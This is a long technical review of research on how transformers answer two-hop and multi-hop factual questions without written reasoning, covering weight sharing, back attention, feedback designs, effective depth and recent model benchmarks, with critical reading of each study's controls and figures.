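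In a first test of the shared copy, Wang and colleagues gave the first four and last four layers of their 8-layer model the same weights, so that the model in effect ran a 4-layer block twice. Out-of-distribution accuracy, which had stayed at zero in the ordinary model, rose, although much more slowly than in-distribution accuracy. The gain cannot come from extra layers or extra weights, because the shared model still has a serial depth of 8 and has half as many layer weights.

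Zhang and colleagues repeated the test and tried to get the same benefit without sharing weights. In one version, they trained the upper four layers on all single facts in an extra phase, feeding token embeddings straight into layer 5. In another, they trained the lower and upper halves separately on the single facts and trained the whole stack only on two-hop examples.

| Training | Only first hop out of distribution | Only second hop | Both hops |
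|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | over 80% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Extra training of upper half | 6% | nearly 100% | 4% |
| Both halves trained separately | 25% | high | 15% |
| Shared weights | 97% | 97% | 84% |

The last row comes from the main results. For the same shared model, an appendix gives 80% in the first column and 60% in the last, still far above the alternatives. So copying the facts into the upper half solved only part of the problem, because the upper layers also have to recognize the bridge entity in the form the lower layers produce.

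Sharing weights seems to make the two forms match. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's state after layer 5 in a two-hop question with the state of the same entity's own token after layer 1. The cosine similarity was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the shared model, where 1 means that the states point in the same direction. The shared model scored lower on Wikidata facts written as natural language, with 79% when only the second hop was out of distribution and 66% when both were. Others have since run two-hop tests on much larger looped models.

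### Changing the training data instead

An ordinary transformer can also overcome the out-of-distribution failure if its training data changes, although Wang and colleagues blamed the failure on the transformer's design, which keeps its layers from sharing stored facts. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used a smaller world of 200 entities and 20 relations and added a second version of each individual fact, with a meaningless placeholder token in front. The placeholder moves the fact one position to the right, so its relation sits where the second relation sits in a two-hop question. They added no out-of-distribution two-hop examples. After long training, the model answered the out-of-distribution questions with full accuracy, but without the extra versions its accuracy stayed near zero.

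The fix failed when only the out-of-distribution facts appeared in the new format, and partly worked when only some of them did. When Venuto and Venuto removed the ordinary two-hop examples, the model couldn't answer any two-hop questions, in or out of distribution. They think that the in-distribution facts, which appear both in the new format and in two-hop examples, connect the second lookup to the remaining facts. They did not trace where the model stores the facts.

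At the original scale of 2,000 entities, out-of-distribution accuracy was still below 100% when training ended, and giving the new format to only some of the out-of-distribution facts no longer helped. The method also requires rewriting every fact that might serve as a second step. Because the layers still have separate weights, a model that looks up the second fact in its upper layers would still need the extra copy.

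## 2025: back attention, which lets an early layer read later ones

In February 2025, Yu and colleagues first described back attention, in which an early layer reads later hidden states before the model runs again. They published an extended version at EMNLP that November. Back attention can be added to a trained model without changing its existing weights, whereas Wang and colleagues had to share weights between layers before training.

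### Why the bridge entity often beats the answer

Yu and colleagues took two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset and put them in the possessive form, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In 568 of these questions, all three entities are people. For each one, they checked which of three candidates Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, ranked highest:

- the correct answer (Leopold) in 52.3% of cases
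- the bridge entity (Maria) in 42.4%
- the person one reaches by skipping the first relation (Constanze, Mozart's own wife) in 5.3%

The bridge entity therefore accounts for almost nine in ten errors. The 52.3% is not the model's accuracy on two-hop questions in general, because the three figures add up to 100%, so they seem to count only these candidates, and because Yu and colleagues had already removed rare types of question. On 3,484 two-hop questions that they used later, five other models answered only 4% to 12% correctly.

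To find out where the wrong answers come from, they developed a method called logit flow. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Logit flow scores each neuron, meaning one small component of a feed-forward or attention block, by how much it raises the log probability of the predicted token s:

Imp(v) = log p(s | h^(l-1) + v) − log p(s | h^(l-1))

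Here v is the vector that the neuron adds in layer l, and p(s | x) is the probability the model would give s if x were its final hidden state. Neurons in early layers rarely raise the answer's probability directly, so Yu and colleagues scored them by how strongly they activate the 300 most important attention neurons. Adding up the scores by layer and position shows where the prediction comes from.

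They first mapped 889 single facts such as "Mozart's mother is". As Geva and colleagues had found, the model gathers general information about the subject before it uses the relation. It uses the relation at "mother" and at the last position, where deeper layers pick out Maria. In Llama 2 7B, the general information about an entity comes mostly from layers 7 to 20 and the combination with a relation from layers 20 to 31. (Yu and colleagues number the layers from 0, so layer 31 is the last.)

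In the two-hop question, the causal mask makes the states at "mother" the same as in the single-fact question, so they strongly encode "Maria" in the upper layers. When the model gets the question wrong, the last position picks up this information at about layer 28. This is too late for layers 7 to 20, which would have added general information about Maria. Layers 28 to 31 can still do part of the second lookup, which makes "Leopold" more likely, but the same information makes "Maria" even more likely.

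Suppose the two names start with equal logits, and reading the "mother" state adds 1 to Leopold's logit and 3 to Maria's. Maria is then e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely as Leopold, even though the second lookup partly worked.

Yu and colleagues agree with Biran and colleagues that the first hop finishes too late for the layers best suited to the second. Biran and colleagues suggest that the remaining layers lack the second fact, while Yu and colleagues find that these layers hold some of it but that the bridge entity outweighs it. If Yu and colleagues are right, suppressing the bridge entity near the output might correct some answers without extra layers.

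Their main evidence is that the position of the first relation ("mother") matters more in wrong answers than in correct ones. They measured this with logit flow and activation patching, which replaces a hidden state to see how much the output changes.

| Model | Method | Importance of first relation, correct cases | Importance, cases where the model gave the bridge entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Activation patching | 1.7% | 5.4% |
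| Llama 3.1 8B | Logit flow | 6.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activation patching | 5.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Logit flow | 17.5% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Activation patching | 11.2% | 21.5% |

The pattern holds in all three models, but part of it is expected, because logit flow traces support for whatever the model predicts. If the prediction is Maria, the position that encodes Maria should score highly, whatever the reason the model didn't predict Leopold. The table is therefore better evidence of where the wrong answer comes from than of why the second lookup was weak.

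Liu and colleagues explain the late activity at the last position differently. They think that early layers can recall likely answers directly and that attention in deeper layers then extracts the relevant answer from these.

### How the added step works

Back attention has five steps:

1. The model runs the whole prompt through all its layers and keeps the hidden states.
2. The input to a chosen early layer, hs, supplies the queries.
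3. The states from later layers, ht, supply the keys and values.
4. The model adds the result, B, to hs.
5. The model runs again from the early layer to the last one, and the second run gives the answer.

Steps 2 and 3 use the ordinary attention formula with different inputs:

B = Softmax( (hs W_q)(ht W_k)^T / √d' ) (ht W_v) W_o

The four W matrices are new, and d' is the width of the queries and keys. In ordinary attention, all three inputs come from the same layer. Here the query comes from a low layer, and ht can be either one higher layer or all of them stacked together. In the pretrained models, Yu and colleagues stacked the outputs of every layer from the chosen one to the last, which makes 26 layers if the chosen one is layer 6 of a 32-layer model. For the six-token Mozart prompt, the softmax then spreads the last position's attention across 26 × 6 = 156 states.

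Back-patching also sends hidden states from later layers to earlier ones, but the experimenter has to pick the layers, and each state stays at its own token position. Back attention learns which layers and positions to read. It can also read the current token's later layers, which the Feedback Transformer cannot do because its memory covers only earlier tokens.

Yu and colleagues' figure of 0.002% for the new weights seems low, since it would mean only about 160,000 of them in Llama 3 8B. The model's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so the four matrices hold 4 × 4,096 × d' weights, and d' would have to be about 10. With a d' of 160, the width they used in a smaller experiment, the total would be 2.6 million weights, or 0.03%, which is still tiny compared with the model.

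Yu and colleagues show where one trained module attends on a single prompt, "Mozart's mother's spouse is". With back attention at layer 6, the last position attends mostly to the states at "mother" after layers 27 to 30, where their diagnosis places Maria. The second run can then look up her husband, as in the 30-layer toy model. On this prompt the module reads from the right place, but the attention weights alone do not prove that the second run looks up Leopold as a fact about Maria.

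### Do early layers need the bridge entity?

Back attention rests on the assumption that a model can do the second hop if it has the bridge entity early enough. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this directly in ordinary models. Shi replaced the bridge entity's name in a second-hop question with a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a given person. At the end of the description, Shi overwrote the hidden state at one layer with the state the model forms when it reads the entity's name in a neutral sentence.

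With no replacement, the models answered 3% to 6% of the questions correctly. Replacing the state in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, or layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, raised this to between 20% and 26%. When the question named the entity, the models got 22% to 34% right, so early replacement achieved most of the possible improvement. Replacement in late layers didn't help.

Another of Shi's experiments roughly indicates how much a perfect version of back attention could improve accuracy. On 213 fill-in-the-blank two-hop questions, Shi supplied the correct bridge state at a suitable layer and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 51% to 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 43% to 57% in Llama 3 8B and from 45% to 58% in Qwen3-8B. These gains of 13 to 17 percentage points are substantial, but the models still got many questions wrong. Back attention also has to find the bridge entity, which Shi supplied here.

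The lower layers are also a sensible destination because small models trained from scratch look up single facts there. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the entity in three neighboring lower layers, accuracy on single facts fell sharply.

It is less clear that back attention's combination of an early query with late keys and values is the best one. Mu and Wang moved parts of the attention computation from a later loop to the first loop in two looped models, on questions whose facts were in the prompt. Moving the late queries fixed 87% and 98% of the errors that the later loop corrected. Moving the late keys and values from the relevant facts fixed only 26% and 33%, where guessing would give 25%. However, unlike back attention, the experiment had no second run in which the early layers could update their queries.

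### One layer against two

Yu and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers. Some problems had two numbers between 0 and 99 ("a+b="). Others had three ("c+d+e="), so the model had to add two of them before adding the third. The training and test sets each had 12,150 two-number sums and 6,188 three-number sums.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 layer | 83.8% |
| 1 layer with back attention | 93.8% |
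| 2 layers | 92.5% |

The one-layer model with back attention has 56.7% of the two-layer model's weights but about the same serial depth, because its single layer runs twice with an attention step in between. This suggests that back attention let one layer do the work of two. The comparison is the best controlled in the paper, since Yu and colleagues trained all three models on the same data. However, it lacks a one-layer model that simply runs its layer twice, as a looped transformer does, so it can't show whether back attention adds anything beyond repeating the layer.

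The test data is a smaller problem. There are only 100 × 100 = 10,000 different two-number sums, so a set of 12,150 must contain repeats. The test set probably also contains many sums from the training set, and Yu and colleagues say the model is meant to memorize two-number sums. Overlap is less of a problem for three-number sums, because there are a million of them and two random sets of 6,188 would share only about 38. But Yu and colleagues report one accuracy for each model, apparently covering both types of problem. They also report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the 1.3-point lead over the two-layer model could be chance.

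### Back attention in pretrained models

Next, Yu and colleagues added back attention to Llama 7B, froze the model's own weights and trained only the new matrices on the three-number sums. They repeated this for each layer in turn. The model got 67.1% right without back attention. Accuracy varied widely when back attention fed into one of layers 0 to 5, peaked at 93.2% with layer 6 and declined steadily for higher layers.

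This sweep is the closest to a matched control for the pretrained models. Every version added the same kind of matrices and used the same training data, so fine-tuning alone cannot explain why the choice of layer mattered. The decline after layer 6 fits the theory, because a module that feeds into a higher layer leaves fewer layers for the second run. Such a module also has fewer later states to read, which could explain some of the decline. Yu and colleagues are less sure about the instability below layer 6. They suggest that adding information at layer 5 may disturb the model while it is still building features of the input.

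They then used layer 6 in five other models and tested them on five datasets:

- 1-Digit-Composite (1,640 problems) has short calculations with one-digit numbers.
- SVAMP (1,000) and MultiArith (600) have arithmetic word problems.
- TwoHop (3,484) has two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset.
- StrategyQA (2,290) has yes-or-no questions that need several unstated facts.

Each cell gives accuracy in percent before and after adding back attention.

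| Model | 1-Digit-Composite | SVAMP | MultiArith | TwoHop | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.7 → 97.0 | 55.7 → 69.3 | 21.1 → 88.9 | 11.5 → 47.8 | 65.1 → 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 → 98.5 | 56.0 → 70.7 | 30.0 → 86.2 | 8.8 → 42.7 | 65.4 → 87.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.3 → 92.9 | 44.3 → 62.0 | 15.0 → 52.8 | 6.5 → 37.0 | 62.0 → 86.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.9 → 87.4 | 63.0 → 71.7 | 26.1 → 47.2 | 8.8 → 40.1 | 71.5 → 87.8 |
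| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.0 → 98.2 | 81.7 → 83.0 | 82.8 → 87.9 | 3.9 → 34.6 | 71.2 → 91.4 |

Accuracy rose in all 25 cases. Yu and colleagues report improvements of 15% to over 70%, but the gains in their results range from 1.3 percentage points (Qwen2.5 on SVAMP) to 67.8 (Llama 3 on MultiArith). On TwoHop, every model gained between 30 and 36 points but still got fewer than half the questions right.

### How much of the gain is the architecture?

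The table doesn't isolate the effect of back attention. Yu and colleagues got the "before" figures zero-shot, by asking the original models the questions with no examples and no extra training. The "after" figures come from models with back attention modules that they had fine-tuned, so part of the gain could come from the fine-tuning itself.

Fine-tuning could help by teaching a model the expected answer format, for example to give a name immediately instead of starting a sentence. Unfamiliarity with the format may explain why Qwen2.5, the largest of the five models, starts with the lowest score on TwoHop. Fine-tuning could also teach a model which answers are common for a type of question.

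The StrategyQA results make this more plausible. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights scored 86.3%, and Llama 3 with 8 billion scored 86.2%. If the gains came only from better use of facts the models already held, one would expect the larger model to keep its lead.

Yu and colleagues also don't say how they divided the questions in these five datasets into training and test sets, or whether they trained one module for all five datasets or a separate one for each. Their appendices give the settings for the small addition models but no split for the pretrained models. If the test questions were among the training questions, the results would partly measure memorization. The TwoHop scores are evidence against wholesale memorization, since a model that had memorized the answers should get more than half of them right.

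Training and test sets with no questions in common could still share facts. One common type of question in Yu and colleagues' earlier analysis goes from a person to their country and then to its currency. Many people share a country, so a training question about one Japanese person teaches the second hop for all the others. A good test would keep the bridge entities and their second facts out of the two-hop training questions, as Wang and colleagues did for out-of-distribution composition.

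*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) shows how much the choice of test questions can affect two-hop accuracy in an ordinary 12-layer model. It reports accuracy separately for questions seen in fine-tuning and for new ones, and uses the gap to measure memorization. On another held-out group, accuracy stayed at chance under all nine ways of expanding the training data.

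Two further controls, neither reported by Yu and colleagues, would help separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training. The first is a model with a similar number of new weights, fine-tuned on the same questions but run only once. The weights could be added with LoRA, a standard technique that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. The second control would test whether the late states matter. It would retain back attention's new matrices and fine-tuning, but let the matrices read only the input to layer 6, which contains nothing from later layers. If accuracy rose just as much, access to late states would not be the reason. Running the original model twice would not test this, because the second run would give exactly the same output.

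### A later test with some of the missing controls

Back attention appears to have no published replication. The closest later test is ReFlux, a different method that Ye, Hu and colleagues developed for frozen models in *Write Back the Δ* (2026). Like back attention, ReFlux runs the model twice and writes late information into early layers, but it stays at the same position and sends back only the difference between a later and an earlier state. A small network chooses which pairs of layers to connect.

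Ye and colleagues trained that network on general web text, scientific papers and books, so it had no practice on the test questions. On average, ReFlux raised accuracy by 4.7 points across three models on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of multi-hop questions. Yu and colleagues' table shows much larger gains, of 30 points or more, but the tests differ. In the ReFlux tests, the prompt included the passages with the facts, so models didn't have to recall them, and they could write before answering. In the example that Ye and colleagues print, the model with ReFlux writes the name of the bridge entity before it answers, so the result isn't clear evidence about latent reasoning.

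Their comparisons do show how much a control can change the picture. On Qwen3-4B, they trained LoRA matrices on the same text for the same number of steps:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | New weights | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 53.8% |
| LoRA | 2.9 million | 55.1% |
| ReFlux | 2.2 million | 55.8% |

LoRA alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. Feeding back late states might account for the remaining 0.7 points, but Ye and colleagues did not run this comparison on the multi-hop questions.

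On those questions, they did compare ReFlux with two simpler ways of repeating computation. Recirculation, an earlier method that also runs the model twice, writes a whole late state into an early layer with fixed strength. It gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Repeating four middle layers changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.5 points. A second run alone therefore doesn't explain ReFlux's gains, which seem to depend more on what the model sends back and where.

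Shi's work suggests that training can also move the bridge entity to where the second hop needs it, without a second run. Shi taught models new facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and asked two-hop questions that depended on them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 30% of these correctly. In 25% to 56% of their errors, they answered with the bridge entity, much as Llama 2 7B did in Yu and colleagues' diagnosis. Shi then added a training term that made the state at the end of the description resemble the state for the new entity's own name. Accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, above the original models' 51% to 54% on the same questions with their old facts.

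### The cost of a second run

Yu and colleagues estimate that a model with back attention needs about 1.8 times as much computation per token as an ordinary model. They don't show the calculation, but it follows from the number of layers. A 32-layer model runs all 32 layers once and then repeats layers 6 to 31, which makes 58 layers, or 1.81 times the original number. For the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B, the same calculation gives 1.88. Ye and colleagues measured 1.91 and 1.97 times the original running time for two complete runs, so the estimate is reasonable.

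Yu and colleagues argue that back attention still needs less computation than chain of thought. If an ordinary model needs computation T per token, a written chain of K tokens takes KT, and an answer of M tokens with back attention takes 1.8MT. For a 3-token answer and a 40-token chain, back attention takes 5.4T and the chain takes 40T.

This leaves out the prompt. Back attention operates at every position, so the model has to process the prompt twice as well. If a prompt token needs about as much computation as a generated one, a prompt of N tokens brings the totals to

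chain of thought: (N + K)T

back attention: 1.8(N + M)T

Chain of thought then takes less compute whenever K is less than 0.8N + 1.8M. With a 6-token prompt and a 3-token answer, back attention takes less compute once the chain is longer than about 10 tokens. With a 500-token prompt and the same answer length, that threshold rises to about 405 tokens. Chain of thought may still take longer to respond, because a model can process prompt tokens in parallel but has to generate its reasoning one token at a time.

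The estimate also compares only the amount of computation. Yu and colleagues don't report how accurate the same models are when they write out their reasoning, so the reader can't tell from their figures which method gives more correct answers for the same computation.

Other designs keep the feedback without the second run by letting early layers use later layers' states from the previous token, as the Feedback Transformer does. A version of ReFlux of this kind took 1.02 to 1.08 times as long per generated token as the original models and gained 3.2 to 4.6 points on the multi-hop questions. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the idea into models of up to 4 billion weights, letting every attention and feed-forward block read the outputs of deeper layers at the previous token. Training takes two parallel runs, which avoids the token-by-token training that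 made the Feedback Transformer slow. Generation takes one run with about 1.1% more computation. In the largest model, average accuracy on 17 benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0%.

These less compute-intensive designs still gain depth only from one token to the next, so if the bridge entity first appears at the last token, the model would need a second run before it could answer.

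## 2025: what extra layers buy

An ordinary transformer with more layers has room for a second lookup without an added attention step or a second run, as long as training stores the facts in the extra layers. Research from 2025 found that small models need more layers for longer chains of facts, but that large pretrained models seem to use many of their later layers for other purposes.

### Layers and data for longer chains

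Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. Their larger dataset has 500 invented people in five tiers of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher", and each relation points to someone in the next tier up. The training data contains a profile listing all the facts about each person, and a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test uses questions left out of the sample.

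Every question starts in the bottom tier, so a fact about someone in the second tier can only be a second hop. The model therefore needs only one copy of each fact, and nearly every fact appears in training at the same hop as in the test. This is in-distribution composition, which ordinary transformers can learn.

Even so, the amount of training data needed rose steeply with the number of hops. With 100 starting people and 20 relations, there are 100 × 20² = 40,000 possible two-hop questions, and each extra hop multiplies that by 20. The table shows the smallest training set with which a 12-layer model answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly.

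| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Training questions per first-hop fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 100 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 1,000 |

The thresholds are approximate because Yao and colleagues tried only a few dataset sizes, none below 20,000. But accuracy rises sharply around them. On four-hop questions, it went from 6.3% with 1 million questions to 100% with 2 million. Real text is unlikely to contain anything like 1,000 examples per fact.

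To find the cause, they limited the first two hops of the four-hop questions to a single relation each. The model then needed only 20,000 training questions, and that number rose quickly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that the number of training questions needed depends on the number of relation combinations, not the number of facts in the chain. However, with one fixed relation at each of the first two hops, a model could memorize where those hops lead for each of the 100 starting people and skip a step.

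Yao and colleagues also varied the number of layers, using a smaller dataset and enough questions for a 12-layer model to succeed:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The model needed three layers to exceed 90% accuracy on two-hop questions, four on three-hop questions and five on four-hop questions. The 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions also worked through the hops in order. When Yao and colleagues replaced its hidden states at the last token with those from other questions, the first bridge entity mattered most in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and the later ones in higher layers.

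Layers beyond the minimum did not reduce the need for data. On the smaller dataset, the 12-layer model needed 80,000 four-hop questions, and so did versions with 24 and 36 layers, which also had many more weights. With 40,000, all three scored between 9% and 11%.

Yao and colleagues support the link between hops and layers with a proof. For a model with L layers, H attention heads, and hidden states of d numbers stored with p bits each, they show that some sets of relations require

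L ≥ k / (8 · p · d · H)

The relations come before the person's name in these questions, so the last few positions can get information about them only through attention, which carries a limited number of bits per layer. A chain of k relations can lead to exponentially many outcomes, so describing it takes a number of bits proportional to k. The proof assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the person named. The bound is also far too loose to explain the table. For the 12-layer model, with 768-number states, 12 heads and 32-bit numbers, the bound's denominator is about 2.4 million, so a single layer satisfies the bound for up to that many hops.

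Changing the order of training helped much more than adding layers. Yao and colleagues first trained the 12-layer model on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones, without increasing the total number of training steps. On the larger dataset, the model reached perfect accuracy with 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Including the 132,000 easier questions, the training set was about a ninth of its original size. Mixing the same questions from the start gave only modest gains. In the staged version, the first lookup formed in the lower layers early in training, and the other lookups formed above it in later stages.

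### What pretrained models do with their later layers

Large language models have far more than five layers, but they may not use them to chain facts. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time on grade-school math problems and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

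change in layer l = ‖c_l − c'_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

Here c_l is what layer l normally adds to the hidden state, and c'_l is what it adds when an earlier layer is skipped. If later layers build on a layer's result, skipping that layer should change what they add.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network had a large effect on later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on them, although it changed the model's next-token prediction just as much. Csordás and colleagues then decoded the hidden state after each layer as if it were the final layer's output. From about the middle of the network, the most likely tokens increasingly matched the final ones. They conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of answers the model has already found.

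For multi-hop questions, they computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_l:

depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

If three layers had importance 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score would be 1.7. A model that uses later layers for later hops should score higher on questions with more hops, but the score did not rise with the number of hops or with the difficulty of math problems.

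This is weaker evidence against latent two-hop reasoning than it may seem. The score counts only a layer's effect on later tokens, so it would largely miss a second lookup in the upper layers of the last token before the answer. Csordás and colleagues also used 20 random questions per level, without selecting ones the model could answer, and there is no reason to expect a model that fails at long chains to use more layers on them.

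Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow model, Qwen2.5 1.5B (28 layers), with a deeper one, Qwen2.5 14B (48 layers). They trained linear functions to predict the hidden states at each layer of the larger model from those at each layer of the smaller one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 24 of the larger model corresponds roughly to layer 14 of the smaller one. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new steps, its last layers should have had no good match. Csordás and colleagues infer that it spreads the same computation over more layers. However, they measured prediction error over the whole hidden state, so the test might miss a second lookup that changes only a small part of it.

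Other Qwen2.5 models show similar proportions. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) located the layer where each network switches from overwriting its hidden state to reinforcing it. On a test of everyday language understanding, this was layer 16 of 28 in the 1.5B and 7B models, 27 of 48 in the 14B model and 43 of 64 in the 32B model. Models trained to write long chains of thought did not switch later, so their better reasoning seems to come from the extra text.

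Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree with Hu and colleagues. They gave models short family stories that require chaining 2 to 10 relations, all stated in the prompt, and looked only at the token position where the model predicts the answer. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Curth and colleagues think Hu and colleagues missed the effect by averaging over many tokens and defining difficulty loosely.

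They also fine-tuned all the weights of older models on the stories. These models worked out long chains in later layers than short ones, as one would expect from step-by-step processing, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Models fine-tuned with LoRA on the attention weights alone kept both abilities, but reached their answers at about the same layer however long the chain was, perhaps because a general language model needs its layers for other work.

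The training objective could also explain why pretrained models use so little of their depth. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers with 244 million weights from scratch on math problems, and in the few examples they examined, these models did use more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when they trained the models to predict only the answers, not the questions. On one set of longer multiplication and division problems, answer-only training raised the ordinary transformer's accuracy from 41% to 48%. It raised the accuracy of MoEUT, which shares weights between layers, from 36% to 63%.

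### What a deeper network could do in principle

Some problems need far fewer layers than steps. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size can solve two problems that, under standard complexity assumptions, a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve for all input lengths. The first is recognizing regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with fixed memory can check while reading from left to right. The second is graph connectivity, or whether a chain of links leads from one point to another.

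The graph construction works by doubling. The network first records which pairs of points are directly linked. In each round, it marks points i and j as connected if some point k is connected to both, in the right order. After one round it knows every connection of up to two links, after two rounds up to four, and after three up to eight. Each round takes two layers, and setup and output take 18, so a graph with n points needs

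layers = 18 + 2 · ⌈log2 n⌉

A 32-layer model could therefore handle 128 points, and an 80-layer model about 2.1 billion.

The construction saves layers by using n³ filler tokens as working space for n points, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion points. It also uses an idealized form of attention, and some of its heads read later tokens, which ordinary language models cannot do. Applying the same method to a four-hop question about stored facts would also take a lot of computation, because the model would have to work out where the last two relations lead from every possible person before identifying the person the first two lead to.

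Nor does the proof show that training would find such weights. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this only for a regular language, in which the model tracks the result of repeatedly shuffling five objects. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest sequence that each size handled with at least 95% accuracy. The results fit

layers ≈ 4.8 · log2 n − 15.8

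which gives a length of about 55 for 12 layers and 310 for 24. These are the best of several runs for each depth. They did not train a model on graph connectivity.

Ordinary pretraining can fail to teach even a simple chain. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained transformers with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens each. He then gave them three people's birth years, followed by three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of a person from the second group, and guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Only the 8B model did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Allen-Zhu argues that whether a network can learn a solution matters far more than whether it can represent one.

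### Two and three hops in newer models

The largest commercial models have nevertheless become much better at answering multi-hop questions without CoT. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested them on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" These questions use facts that models already know, which matters because Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that models fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine two of them, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one.

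Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%, and so that the two facts were unlikely to appear together in training. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. Without CoT, accuracy was much lower:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
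| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

All models scored at or near chance on four hops. Adding a count from 1 to 300 after the question as filler nearly doubled Opus 4's two-hop score and Gemini's three-hop score. This filler adds positions but barely changes the serial depth, so a large part of the difference between the top and bottom of the table is unrelated to the number of layers.

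The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google offers no way to turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimates a just under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores. The results also depend on the choice of facts. On better-known facts, Opus 4 with filler rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%.

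When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So the model can chain several steps in one pass when it doesn't have to recall the facts from its weights. That fits the idea that the facts are missing from the layers where later hops need them, but looking up a fact in the prompt may simply take fewer layers than recalling it.

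Most models have improved only modestly since then. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani estimated from 24 informal prompts that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do about two or three hops, far fewer than the looped GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*).

### Why model size does not isolate depth

It is tempting to credit these gains to deeper networks, but the developers have not published how many layers GPT-4, Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro has. Where the figures are public, layers and weights do not rise together reliably, as a list from Curth and colleagues shows:

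| Model | Weights | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.1 billion | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | 32 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 40 |

Larger models don't always have more layers. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, has more than Llama 3.1 8B, and the 3B Qwen model has more than the 7B one. When depth does grow with size, width grows too. Allen-Zhu's 8B model has 32 layers and the 1.3B model has 24, but the 8B model's hidden states are also twice as wide, so its better score on the birth-year question could come from the extra layers or the extra width.

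Width can itself help with multi-hop questions, because a wider model has more weights in which to store the extra copies of facts that later hops require. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also gives theoretical constructions that answer k-hop questions without CoT by using much larger embeddings or a feed-forward block whose width grows with the number of stored facts. Training data is another confound. More text gives a fact more chances to appear as the second step of a longer statement, and Yao and colleagues' curriculum shows how much the choice and order of examples can matter when the architecture is fixed.

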